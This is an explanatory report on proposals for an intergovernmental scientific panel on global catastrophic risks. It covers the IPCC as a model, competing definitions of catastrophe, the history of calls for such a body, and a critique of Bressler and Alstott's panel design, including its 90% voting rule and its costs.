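# Proposals for an intergovernmental scientific panel on global catastrophic risks

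## What a scientific panel does and which risks it would cover

An intergovernmental scientific panel on global catastrophic risks is a proposed international body that would regularly review what researchers know about events that could kill a large share of humanity or bring down civilisation. The events usually named are nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Academics, non-governmental organisations and the UN Secretary-General have called for a standing assessment of such risks, but as of December 2026 nobody has created one. The proposals draw heavily on the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

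### The IPCC as a model

The IPCC produces scientific assessments. For each one, a team of experts reads the existing research on a subject and sets out what it establishes, how confident they are in those findings, and where specialists still disagree. The team does no new research. Climate negotiators don't have time to read thousands of papers and often wouldn't know which to believe, so the experts do that reading once, on behalf of all governments.

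Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. That December, the UN General Assembly endorsed their decision in resolution 43/53, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988). According to the IPCC, the panel's first task under the resolution was to review the science of climate change, its social and economic impact and the possible responses, and to suggest elements for a future climate convention.

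The IPCC did not keep the policy part of that task for long. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), written to help the designers of a panel on antimicrobial resistance, describes how the work was divided after the first IPCC report came out in 1990. A new negotiating committee took over the drafting of policy responses and produced the UN climate convention of 1992, while the IPCC remained the scientific and technical adviser. This division still holds. An IPCC fact sheet (2024) describes the panel's assessments as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. Authors may discuss what a response option would entail, but they do not tell governments which one to choose.

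The IPCC has 195 governments as members. Their delegates meet in plenary sessions at least once a year and decide by consensus on the IPCC's budget, its work programme and the outline of each report. They also elect a bureau of scientists to lead the work for one assessment cycle. The current bureau, elected in July 2023, has 34 members, according to Helmholtz Klima's *New leadership for the IPCC*. The IPCC does not pay them.

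Three working groups carry out the assessments. One covers the physical science, another covers impacts and adaptation, and the third covers mitigation, meaning ways to limit climate change. Two co-chairs lead each group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Hundreds of unpaid authors, whom the bureau selects from nominees, work under them. Hughes and colleagues count only 15 people in the permanent secretariat in Geneva, plus a temporary support unit of five to ten people for each working group.

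A full round of IPCC reports takes five to eight years. The panel has completed six rounds. The seventh began in July 2023 and is due to end with a synthesis report by late 2029, according to the IPCC's *Seventh Assessment Report* page. Each main report comes with a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line before publication.

Membership gives governments power over the work, including its timing. Since 2024 they have failed at six meetings in a row to agree when the current cycle's three working group reports should appear. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the sixth failure, in Addis Ababa in October, some governments want all three reports out in time for the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's formal review of collective progress, which ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing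 the reports on impacts and mitigation afterwards. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could meet the 2028 date only if governments settled the timetable by the end of 2026.

Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December the IPCC agreed a budget for 2027, which keeps the work going, but put off the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. By Skea's estimate, a decision in March would come too late for the stocktake.

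### Two kinds of panel and three tests

In an intergovernmental panel such as the IPCC, states are the members, commission the reports and approve the summaries. The main alternative is an independent expert panel, whose members are scientists serving in a personal capacity. Governments receive its reports but do not approve them. The UN chose this form for artificial intelligence. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes, the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, committed governments to an independent international scientific panel on AI. The same paper cites two governance researchers, Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who would still involve policymakers in that panel's work, as the IPCC does.

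People who study assessment bodies commonly judge them by three tests. Credibility means specialists accept the science in the reports as sound. Relevance means the reports answer questions decision-makers face, in time to be useful. Legitimacy means the countries and people affected regard the process as fair and see their own experts and concerns represented. Hughes and colleagues use very similar criteria when they ask for outputs that are "legitimate, trusted, and actionable".

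The tests conflict, and much of the argument over a panel's form is about how much of one to give up for more of another. Government membership helps with legitimacy. When developing countries objected to the first IPCC report, the panel's first chairman replied in effect that many of them would not trust an assessment if their own scientists and officials had taken no part in it. Hughes and colleagues add that membership also helps with relevance, because officials who have commented on a draft already know its contents and feel some ownership of the result.

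Having governments as members can also make a panel less credible. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought the IPCC's consensus rule had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates of risk. They expected a similar body for AI to face the same pressure from developers and rival states. These are opinions rather than measurements of bias, but the concern is fair. There is no obvious way to shield a panel from interested governments while keeping the authority it gets from having them all as members. Their membership also does not guarantee that a report will be relevant, since governments can delay it until after the decision it was meant to inform, as the dispute over the timetable suggests.

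### How bad is catastrophic?

A panel would need a definition of global catastrophic risk to decide which risks to cover, and the literature offers several. The term usually means a risk of very great harm worldwide. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review commissioned by the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, found no settled definition beyond that. They trace the best-known early definition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. In 2016 a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that funds work on such risks, raised the threshold to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population.

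In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) set the threshold higher still, at the loss of a quarter of humanity together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, within years or decades. They call the loss of a tenth "global decimation". They chose these figures because a 10% loss has some historical precedent and a 25% loss has none, but they acknowledge that both are partly arbitrary. Luke Kemp, the lead author, had himself used the 10% threshold three years earlier in a survey of governance written with Catherine Rhodes.

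*The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (Bressler and Alstott, 2023) gives the most detailed design for a panel. The panel would cover only risks that could cause a global collapse of civilisation or human extinction, and the design sets no minimum death toll.

This comes close to what other writers call existential risk, the part of global catastrophic risk that threatens extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Toby Ord, another philosopher, writes of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Kemp and colleagues object that deciding what counts as lost potential requires first settling what humanity ought to value in the long run, and they prefer to study extinction and collapse directly. Sundaram and Mani similarly define existential risk as extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. Their definition differs from Bressler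 and Alstott's definition of global catastrophic risk mainly in the word "irreversible". Supporters of "a panel on global catastrophic risks" can therefore have quite different remits in mind.

The Black Death would meet a threshold of 10% of the world's population killed, but not one of 25%. The online version of the IPGCR design, *The Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks*, puts the toll of the fourteenth-century plague at about 50 million people, or 13% of everyone then alive. A HuffPost article announcing the 2016 report gives a figure closer to one in six. Estimates for the period are rough, but both of these fall between the two thresholds.

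| Definition | Threshold | Deaths this would mean today | Is the Black Death in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses | 10 million | Yes |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2016 | 10% of humanity | About 830 million | Yes |
| Kemp and colleagues | 25% of humanity and severe disruption of critical systems | About 2.1 billion | No |
| Bressler and Alstott | Global collapse of civilisation, or extinction | No figure | No |

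The IPGCR definition covers a disaster only if civilisation collapses worldwide, so the design expressly excludes the Black Death, the Second World War (which killed about 3% of the world population) and the 1918 influenza. A plague that killed the same share of people today as the Black Death did would kill more than a billion, but would still be out of scope without such a collapse. The 10-million-death threshold is low enough to include the war and the 1918 influenza, and possibly Covid-19, for which Sundaram and Mani give 7 million deaths and an upper estimate of 20 million. A panel using that threshold would spend much of its time on disasters that health and relief agencies already plan for.

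The threshold affects which scenarios the panel must analyse more than which hazards (sources of possible catastrophe) it covers. For example, it determines whether the panel must analyse a pandemic that kills one person in eight, or only one that ends organised society. Pandemics would be covered either way, because a hazard qualifies if any plausible version of it is severe enough, and the worst imaginable pandemic crosses all four thresholds. A higher threshold also leaves less historical evidence to reason from. Bressler and Alstott name only one event that may have reached theirs, the eruption of the Toba volcano in Sumatra some 74,000 years ago, and its effect on the human population is disputed.

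The 10% threshold is arbitrary, but there are good practical reasons to use it. Anyone can check a scenario against it, whereas experts would first have to agree on what a global collapse is. It also includes catastrophes that many people would survive, where advice on preparation could do the most good.

### The gap that proponents see

International bodies already deal with most of these hazards one at a time. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), first written in 2019, mapped this coverage and found it very uneven. A UN committee, a warning network and an advisory group of space agencies deal with asteroids. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation of about 500 staff with its own science advisers, while the Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people and no means of verification. Catastrophic uses of AI and solar geoengineering,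 the deliberate cooling of the planet, were largely or completely neglected. Rhodes and Kemp concluded that no central body had the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them.

A body that covers a hazard may not study its extreme cases. Sundaram and Mani could not tell whether the governance of biosecurity and nuclear war, though relatively advanced, took account of catastrophic scenarios. Kemp and colleagues make a similar complaint about the IPCC, citing text analyses which found that its reports gave less space to warming of 3°C or more than the likelihood of such warming would justify.

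Assessing hazards one at a time also hides what they have in common. A large asteroid would kill many of its victims indirectly, by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Rhodes and Kemp point out that a super-volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could have very similar effects. All three could therefore require feeding billions of people through several years of failed harvests, a problem that isn't covered by an asteroid committee, volcanologists or arms control treaties. Bressler and Alstott use this gap to argue for a body that would assess only the extreme outcomes, across all hazards, so that policymakers could compare risks on a like-for-like basis and see how one might set off another.

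Their claim is narrower than the one Rhodes and Kemp make. A panel that writes assessments could help governments foresee catastrophes, but it would have no power to coordinate the response to one, and it would not fix the weak enforcement that Rhodes and Kemp found in existing treaties. It would also have few studies to assess that use the field's own terms. Sundaram and Mani searched the Scopus database for work up to 2024 and found 455 documents on "existential risk" and 131 on "global catastrophic risk". Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of that literature, and authors in Africa for 1.1%. A panel would also draw on research on pandemics and nuclear winter, most of which uses neither phrase. But a cross-hazard panel would most need studies that treat these risks together, and those come overwhelmingly from a few rich countries. A panel that relied on them would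 start with a legitimacy problem.

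## Who has called for a panel, and when

Most people who have asked for a regular review of catastrophic risks work in a few rich countries. Only one call, from 2023, describes a new international panel that would cover every hazard. Other authors want a periodic UN report, a body of experts or a wider role for the IPCC, and several want governments to act on the risks but don't say who should assess them.

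### Before the pandemic

Richard Posner, then a judge on a US federal appeals court, made an early case for official review in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He argued that some scientific research, such as particle accelerator experiments, might itself cause a disaster. He proposed a federal board to review projects in such fields and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. The board would have been a national regulator, not an international assessment body, and the United States has not created it. Congress did order a broader review of catastrophic risks in a 2022 law, and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published the result in 2024.

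At the UN, early efforts concerned future generations more than catastrophes. Rhodes and Kemp describe a failed push at the Rio+20 summit in 2012 for an ombudsman for future generations, who would have worked under the Secretary-General. The Secretary-General followed in 2013 with a report on the needs of future generations, but it created no commitments. Rhodes and Kemp think that a working institution of this kind could have greatly improved the UN's ability to foresee catastrophes.

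The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at the University of Oxford, recommended building international attention and support for reducing existential risk. More specifically, it called for international pandemic exercises involving engineered diseases worse than any natural one, because most planning exercises assumed a modest outbreak and took place within one country. These exercises would help governments rehearse a response but would not give them regular reports on the evidence.

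The Global Challenges Foundation, the Swedish funder behind the 10% threshold, has come closest to producing such an account. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020) covers ten risks, ranging from nuclear war to AI. For each one, it sets out what is at stake, what researchers know and which treaties or organisations deal with the problem. Leading specialists helped prepare the chapters. The next edition, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021), focused on the connections between risks.

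The foundation offered its 2020 report as a complement to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*, which is based on a survey of how likely or severe respondents think risks are. The foundation's report instead examined the evidence, as a panel would. But a private funder chose its subjects and authors, and no government had requested it or was obliged to respond.

The foundation hopes for changes to global governance that go well beyond a panel that writes reports. In 2017 it ran the New Shape Prize, a competition for ideas to remodel global governance, and it later supported one of the winning teams, made up of the economist Augusto Lopez-Claros, the scientist Arthur Dahl and the lawyer Maja Groff. They were working on changes to the UN Charter that would let the UN pass binding laws on catastrophic risks, judge disputes and enforce the results, while states kept most other functions.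 Member states have not adopted any such change.

Rhodes and Kemp, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote their 2019 map of existing governance for the same foundation. None of their five closing suggestions was for a scientific panel. They wanted further work on the UN's capacity for foresight and oversight. They also thought a coordinating body for the whole UN system could be useful if measures against one risk turned out to worsen another.

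They also suggested exploring "tail risk treaties", under which governments would agree in advance to step up action quickly once warning signs of catastrophic change appeared. Somebody would have to watch for those signs and judge when they had appeared. A standing panel could do this, though slowly if it worked at the IPCC's pace.

Rhodes and Kemp also give a reason to hesitate before creating any new body. They point out that intergovernmental organisations are already short of money and that poorer states struggle to take part in the many existing forums. Another forum could leave those states with even less of a voice. This complicates the argument that an intergovernmental panel would be more legitimate than a report by Western academics.

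### Covid-19 and the UN's anniversary

Covid-19 gave advocates an example that every government had experienced. On 28 March 2020, the Commission for the Human Future (2020), an Australian group, called on all nations to prepare a joint plan for humanity's long-term survival. In its report that year, the Global Challenges Foundation wrote that no one would be truly safe until everyone was, and presented the pandemic as the clearest argument yet for cooperation on catastrophic risks in general.

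Toby Ord's *The Precipice* came out in the same month. Ord recommended that governments explore new international institutions for reducing existential risk but did not settle on a design. He also wanted each major power to make a senior official responsible for existential risks that might arise in the next 20 years. Like most writers in 2020, he wanted governments to reduce the risks and saw assessment only as a means to that end.

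In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (2020), the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson tried to measure how much attention the UN had paid to existential risks by examining documents in its digital library. They counted 97 mentions, 67 of which were about nuclear war. Other hazards and existential risk as a general category hardly appeared. They concluded that the UN was neglecting serious threats.

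Ninety-seven is a very small number for such a large archive, but the count depends on vocabulary. An official can write about a devastating pandemic without calling it a risk to human survival. The figures are better evidence that the UN had no common heading for these dangers than that it had ignored each of them.

Boyd and Wilson urged member states to press for UN action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions, similar to what already exists for nuclear war and asteroids. Work on nuclear weapons relies heavily on treaties. Rhodes and Kemp explain that scientists at space agencies and research institutions do most of the work on asteroids, and a UN committee, which had 92 member states at the time of their writing, then passes recommendations to the General Assembly. Copying the asteroid arrangement would probably mean a separate expert group for each neglected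 hazard, rather than one panel covering all of them.

In September 2020 world leaders marked the UN's 75th anniversary with a declaration. They admitted that Covid-19 had caught them off guard and called it a wake-up call to prepare better for other kinds of crises as well. They asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to report back within a year with recommendations for dealing with current and future challenges. They did not ask for a scientific panel, but their request opened the way for the first official proposal for one.

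Guterres responded in September 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, in which he proposed that the UN produce a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years. According to a post for the effective altruism movement, *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* (finm and ab, 2021), Ord was one of the outside experts the UN asked to contribute. He advised that international institutions should start addressing risks worse than Covid-19, including existential ones, and stressed that "future generations" means more than today's young people. Both points appear in *Our Common Agenda*, although other contributors may have made them too.

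finm and ab welcomed the proposals but warned that ambitious talk in international diplomacy usually comes to nothing, and that these were not yet even draft resolutions. Their caution was reasonable. The UN did publish a Global Risk Report in 2025, but it based the report on a perception survey and not on a review of the evidence.

### Calls since 2022

Some authors have turned to the IPCC instead of proposing a new body, because it already has members, procedures and authority. *What lies beneath*, a 2018 report from an Australian climate think tank, accused the IPCC of playing down the most damaging outcomes. It said that climate researchers, the IPCC and UN climate negotiators should treat climate change as an existential risk. In 2022, *Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and colleagues, asked for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, which the IPCC has not agreed to write.

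Modern Diplomacy's *IPCC’s Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk* (2024) repeated the complaint and offered possible reasons for the IPCC's reticence. Thousands of published studies refer to catastrophic risk or climate catastrophe, but the IPCC's assessments of them drop this language. IPCC authors may be holding back, or scientists may lack agreed terms for the subject. If the second explanation is right, a set of definitions would solve much of the problem. The number of studies is weaker evidence than it seems, since a paper that uses the word "catastrophe" may be about a regional flood.

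Bressler and Alstott published the only full design for a panel covering all hazards in September 2023, in the proceedings of a Stanford conference on existential risk. As far as is publicly known, nothing has come of it. In a reply to readers of the online version, *The Intergovernmental Panel On Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*, the author called it "just a proposal" and knew of nobody working to implement it.

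The next opportunity was the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, where governments were to consider Guterres's ideas. *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof' Our Global Governance System* (Day, 2024), written for the United Nations University, cited Ord's estimate of a one in six chance that a catastrophe would end humanity within a century. The only scientific panel that governments agreed to at the summit was the one for AI.

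Meanwhile, the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council had started work on definitions. In 2023 they worked with the Cambridge centre and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a non-profit organisation, to produce a briefing note on hazards with catastrophic or existential potential. Sundaram and Mani's review followed in 2025. This work is useful groundwork for an assessment and shows that parts of the UN system will pay attention to the subject, but it doesn't give anyone a mandate to repeat it.

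The most recent call came from a commission of experts on threats to health in the twenty-first century, which the medical journal *The Lancet* announced in December 2022. Its chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle. The commission launched its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026, and Anderson (2026) reported from the launch in *Is The World Ending?*

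The commissioners began with hundreds of possible threats and kept 17. According to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026), they chose the greatest dangers to health and survival that governments, funders and industry could realistically reduce. They judged that two of these, the malicious use of AI and nuclear war followed by famine, could cause human extinction. The others include pandemics, climate change, smoking and obesity.

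Only their third recommendation resembles a panel. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that they want a "Monitor of 21st Century Global Threats to Health" to track the threats continually. An earlier summary of the project, *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the idea as a rolling annual review, which would be far quicker than the IPCC's cycle.

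The monitor would only partly overlap with a panel on global catastrophic risks. Kanem called the commission's definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive", and most of the entries on its list are chronic problems that health ministries already know well. The commissioners left out three threats that a panel on catastrophic risks would have good reason to study. They considered asteroids and supervolcanoes too unlikely to matter this century. They excluded mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger.

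Obesity's inclusion on the list shows a weakness in definitions based on deaths alone. Obesity will easily kill more than 10 million people by 2100, so a panel with that threshold would have to cover it too, unless its mandate added a second condition, as Kemp and colleagues' definition does.

### What the calls have in common

The table groups the main calls by what their authors wanted. The grouping is approximate in places. The Lancet commission's monitor, for example, could become an expert body or a regular publication.

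| Type of request | Who asked, and when | Assessment or policy? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New panel for all hazards | Bressler and Alstott, 2023 | Assessment only | No known work to create it |
| Periodic UN report | Guterres, 2021 | Assessment, as part of a package of reforms | One report, based on a perception survey |
| Expert body | Posner, 2004 | Review, with power to forbid research | Not created |
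| Expert body | Lancet commission, 2026 | Assessment and policy advice | Too early to tell |
| New task for the IPCC | *What lies beneath*, 2018; Kemp and colleagues, 2022; Modern Diplomacy, 2024 | Mainly assessment | No special report agreed |
| Stronger UN powers or action | Rhodes and Kemp, 2019; Global Challenges Foundation, 2020; Boyd and Wilson, 2020 | Mainly policy | No central body for all hazards |

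Bressler and Alstott separate assessment from policy most clearly, since their panel would let governments set priorities. The Lancet commissioners combine the two by proposing a monitor and also telling governments to build health systems that are ready for these threats and to spend much more on breakthrough innovation. A commission of independent experts can do this freely because no government has to approve its text. An intergovernmental panel would have a much harder time agreeing on a report that told its own members how to spend their money.

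Giving the IPCC a new task is probably the cheapest of these options, and it largely avoids Rhodes and Kemp's worry about adding to an overcrowded system. But it would cover only one hazard, so it could not provide the comparison between hazards that Bressler and Alstott want. A UN report or a new panel could attempt that comparison, but only the panel would be devoted solely to scientific assessment.

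Bressler and Alstott's proposal for a new panel leaves some doubt about how far governments would control it. The published article describes an expert organisation and has "International" in its title, while the online version has "Intergovernmental".

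## The most detailed design, step by step

The panel Bressler and Alstott designed seems to be intergovernmental, whichever title it carries, because governments would elect its leaders, vote on which reports it wrote and endorse the text before publication. Its subject would be much narrower than the IPCC's. A report on climate change, for example, would cover only how warming could bring down civilisation, either directly or by making some other catastrophe more likely or more severe. Reports would cover poverty and inequality only where they added to such a danger.

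The panel would also go further than the IPCC by recommending policies, including untried ones, in its reports on specific risks.

### Who would run it

Bressler and Alstott describe two working groups as an example of how the panel might work. One would write reports on specific risks, for which they suggest nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI, climate change, biodiversity loss, asteroids, supervolcanoes and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The other would write about subjects that cut across these risks, such as forecasting methods, how failures spread through complex systems, international cooperation and the search for unnoticed risks. The panel's governing bodies would choose the actual groups and subjects.

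Every report on a specific risk would follow the same template. It would first review the relevant natural and social science. It would then assess the catastrophe's direct and indirect impacts, how widely they would be felt, when the catastrophe might happen and how likely it is, and would state the uncertainty in these assessments. It would end by discussing ways to avoid or mitigate the catastrophe. The cross-cutting reports would have no fixed structure. All reports would also have a technical summary and a summary for policymakers, and only the summary for policymakers would contain recommendations.

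The template should make it easier to compare reports, which is one of the main reasons for having a single panel. But it only standardizes the headings, so one report could give a numerical probability in its section on likelihood while another describes the likelihood only in words.

Each participating country's government would have one delegate in a Delegates Assembly, serving as both a diplomat and a scientific representative. The Assembly would hold a large meeting in person every five years and a shorter one every year, and would vote remotely in between. It would elect an Executive Board of a chair and three vice-chairs to manage the panel, and a five-member board for each working group. The Executive Board would appoint an editor to lead a separate Review Team, which would organise peer review.

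The design has rules at each level to balance rich and poor countries. At least one vice-chair must come from a developing economy and at least one from a developed economy. On each working group's board, at least two of the five members must come from each category. Each report would have two leaders, one from each category. Similar rules apply to disciplines. For instance, a report on a specific risk would have one leader from the natural or technical sciences and one from the social sciences.

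These rules are sensible but fairly easy to satisfy. "Developing economy" covers both China and Malawi, so the panel could meet every quota without any leader from the poorest countries. The quotas also don't apply to the authors the two leaders recruit. The developed countries with seats on a working group's board would pay for its five to ten support staff, which could give those countries extra influence over the drafting. The IPCC spreads this role more widely. An IPCC budget paper (2025) lists China and France as joint hosts of the support unit for its first working group, and the Netherlands and Singapore as hosts for the second.

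### One report from proposal to publication

Suppose the board of the specific-risks group wanted a report on nuclear weapons. It would put the topic to the delegates, who would have one month to vote yes or no. The panel would ignore late votes, and the report would need 90% approval to go ahead.

The board would then choose the two leaders, who would recruit a task force of unpaid authors with the board's consent. The authors would have about a year to draft the findings and would meet in person two to four times.

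Outside experts would review the first draft. The authors could suggest reviewers, but a volunteer called the Review Monitor would make the final choice. The authors would receive anonymous comments and have to respond to each one, and the Monitor would settle disputes. The review would take several months. The panel would publish the comments and a list of the reviewers with the report, without showing who wrote each comment.

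While the authors revised the draft, the two leaders would write the summaries. All the authors would propose recommendations, and the leaders would decide which to include. The second draft would then go back to the experts, who would concentrate on the new material. It would also go to governments for the first time, and delegates would have two months to comment. The authors would have to consider these comments but would not have to answer them.

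Delegates would also vote on each recommendation at this stage, and the authors would see the results, for example that 68% of delegates approved of recommendation 3. This trial vote is useful because it would let the authors reword or drop an unpopular recommendation before the vote that counted. It would also put pressure on them to weaken any recommendation that looked likely to fall short of 90% approval.

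After final changes, the report would return to the delegates for endorsement. The stages would take roughly two years in total, and the panel would publish each report when it was ready instead of working in long cycles, as the IPCC does.

Every five years, each working group's board would also condense its reports into one overall summary, which delegates would discuss and vote on at an annual meeting. Bressler and Alstott expect these summaries to be the panel's most widely read documents. Only governments would review them, on the grounds that experts had already reviewed the underlying reports. This is a weakness, because it is easy to distort a finding while shortening it.

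The pace could be hard on small governments. If, in one five-year cycle, the panel wrote all 16 reports that Bressler and Alstott suggest, delegates would face a new one about every four months, each with a topic vote, a round of comments and an endorsement. Governments have made similar complaints about the IPCC's timetable. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia argued in October that overlapping reviews and limited government capacity kept developing countries from participating fully. India and Kenya also called for a timetable that allowed developing countries to take part properly.

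But the least developed countries and the small island states wanted the IPCC's reports sooner, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). A two-month window for comments is therefore not obviously unfair to poor countries, though some would probably miss it.

### The 90% rule

Delegates would vote once on a report's findings as a whole, to confirm that these gave a fair account of current knowledge. They would vote on its technical summary section by section and on its summary for policymakers line by line. Each vote would need 90% approval.

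This is easier to meet than the IPCC's consensus rule, under which a single determined government can hold up a decision, though how much easier depends on how many countries vote.

| Countries voting | "Yes" votes needed | "No" votes that block |
|---|---|---|
| 193 (all UN members) | 174 | 20 |
| 120 | 108 | 13 |
| 90 | 81 | 10 |
| 89 | 81 | 9 |
| 50 | 45 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

If all 193 UN members voted, 19 of them could object to a line and it would still pass with 90.2% approval. A twentieth objection would lower approval to 89.6% and remove the line. If only 50 countries voted, six could remove it.

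Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and all of them have stayed out of the 2017 treaty banning them. If they voted together, they could block any line whenever fewer than 90 countries took part. That turnout is realistic, since the reporting service ENB (2025) counted 89 member countries at the IPCC's session in Lima in October 2025. Remote voting might bring in more countries. But a large alliance such as NATO, with 32 members, or the European Union, with 27, could block a line at any turnout.

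The nuclear-armed states rarely agree, so a joint vote is far from certain. If they did want to stop a report on nuclear weapons, they could block the topic before work began, because the topic vote has the same 90% threshold as the line-by-line vote. They could also vote against the findings as a whole. A line that fails is dropped from the summary, but if the findings fail, the panel cannot publish them. Holding a single vote on hundreds of pages prevents haggling over individual findings, but it also lets a minority reject all of them.

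It is also unclear how delegates who don't vote on an endorsement are counted. For topic votes, Bressler and Alstott state that late votes count neither for nor against. For endorsements, they write only that 90% of delegates must approve, which could mean 90% of those who vote or 90% of all delegates. Such gaps are unsurprising in a 15-page paper, but this one matters. If all 193 UN members joined and not voting counted against a text, 174 countries would have to approve every line. Turnout in Lima was below that number, so no text could pass with the same turnout.

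They presumably mean 90% of votes cast, as for topics. That would keep the panel working, but the design sets no minimum turnout. If only 50 countries voted, 45 of them, less than a quarter of the UN's membership, could endorse a report on behalf of the world.

The dispute over the IPCC's timetable shows roughly how much difference the rule would make. Basu names five countries among those resisting the faster schedule: Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya. Under a 90% rule with 89 countries voting, those five could not have blocked the schedule on their own, but they could have with four allies. The rule would protect a panel from one or two isolated objectors but not from a modest coalition, and countries with strong interests at stake usually have allies.

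Bressler and Alstott write that their panel, unlike the IPCC, would not necessarily seek consensus among experts. Report authors could say that experts disagree, and the design encourages them to describe "long tail" possibilities that most experts consider unlikely. But nine in ten governments would still have to approve a sentence about such a possibility before it could appear in the summary for policymakers.

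In a reply to a reader of the online version, Bressler accepted that this would make the panel cautious, noting that the IPCC tends to be more conservative than the US National Climate Assessment, which needs only one country's agreement. Bressler still saw value in the result, because it would show which policies were acceptable worldwide. This is a good defence of cautious recommendations but a weaker defence of cautious science, since the most alarming scenarios are the reason for having the panel.

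### Creating it and paying for it

The UN General Assembly would create the panel by resolution, as one of its subsidiary bodies. Countries would then appoint delegates, the delegates would elect the Executive Board, and the Board would draft the rules and propose working groups for the Assembly's approval. Bressler and Alstott think such a resolution is achievable because the General Assembly passes most of its resolutions without a vote, including the one that endorsed the IPCC in 1988.

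No country has a veto in the General Assembly, and governments agreed in 2024 to set up a scientific panel on AI, so the idea is not far-fetched. But the argument from past resolutions is weak. Sponsors usually negotiate a text in advance and withdraw it if it has little support, so the resolutions that reach the floor are not a fair sample of proposals. The 1988 resolution is also an imperfect precedent, because it endorsed a panel that two UN agencies had already founded. No government is known to have offered to sponsor a resolution for this panel.

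On cost, Bressler and Alstott cite a 2016 document that put the IPCC's budget at about $4.5 million a year, a figure now well out of date. The IPCC proposed a budget of 12.1 million Swiss francs for 2026, and La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* reports that governments approved $11.7 million for 2027. The panel often spends less than it plans. An IPCC fundraising paper (2026) put actual spending in 2025 at 6.9 million francs.

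These budgets also leave out a lot. UN agencies pay for the two most senior posts in the IPCC's secretariat, governments host its support units and many of its meetings, and its authors are unpaid.

The IPCC's standard rates allow a rough estimate of the new panel's cost. The IPCC budgets 4,000 francs for each journey and adds 17% for meeting costs. If the panel paid for 20 authors of each report to attend three meetings, a report would cost about 280,000 francs. All 16 suggested reports would cost 4.5 million over five years, or 0.9 million a year. An annual assembly the size of an IPCC plenary would add about 0.8 million, and a secretariat the size of the IPCC's would add 3.2 million. The total is just under 5 million francs a year, not counting support staff funded by rich countries.

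The number of travelling authors is a guess, but even doubling it would add less than a million francs a year. Bressler and Alstott were therefore right that the panel would be cheap by the standards of international organisations. A panel that met only online would be cheaper still. The IPCC calculated that it could cut its spending to about 3 million francs a year by holding every meeting online, no longer editing, translating or printing its new reports, and making other savings.

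Even small sums can be hard to raise. The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, which came to only 3.8 million francs in 2025. If contributions stay at that level and spending goes ahead as planned, its fund will be empty by the end of 2028. In mid-2026, the IPCC's deputy secretary warned that only 19% of that year's budget had arrived, according to PINA, a Pacific news agency. Governments have since agreed the 2027 budget, but Carbon Brief quotes Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the working group on physical science, as saying that work will continue "under very difficult conditions".

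Much of the shortfall comes from the United States, which has provided about 30% of all contributions to the IPCC's main fund since 1989. According to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, the fund has shrunk by roughly 30% in recent years because of the loss of US money and uneven support from other countries.

Bressler and Alstott explain who would pay for the support staff, but not who would cover the panel's other costs. A subsidiary body of the General Assembly could in principle draw on the UN's regular budget, to which all members must contribute. This would be more dependable than donations, but they do not propose it.

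### Would it polarise the subject?

A reader of the online version worried that a panel modelled on the IPCC would make catastrophic risks as politically divisive as climate change. The reader argued that the IPCC developed when governments were keen to cooperate on the environment, yet still did little to change climate policy. Since then, rivalry between states and populist hostility to international institutions have grown, and many voters now resent being told what to do by a global body of experts. The reader thought efforts led by individual countries would be safer.

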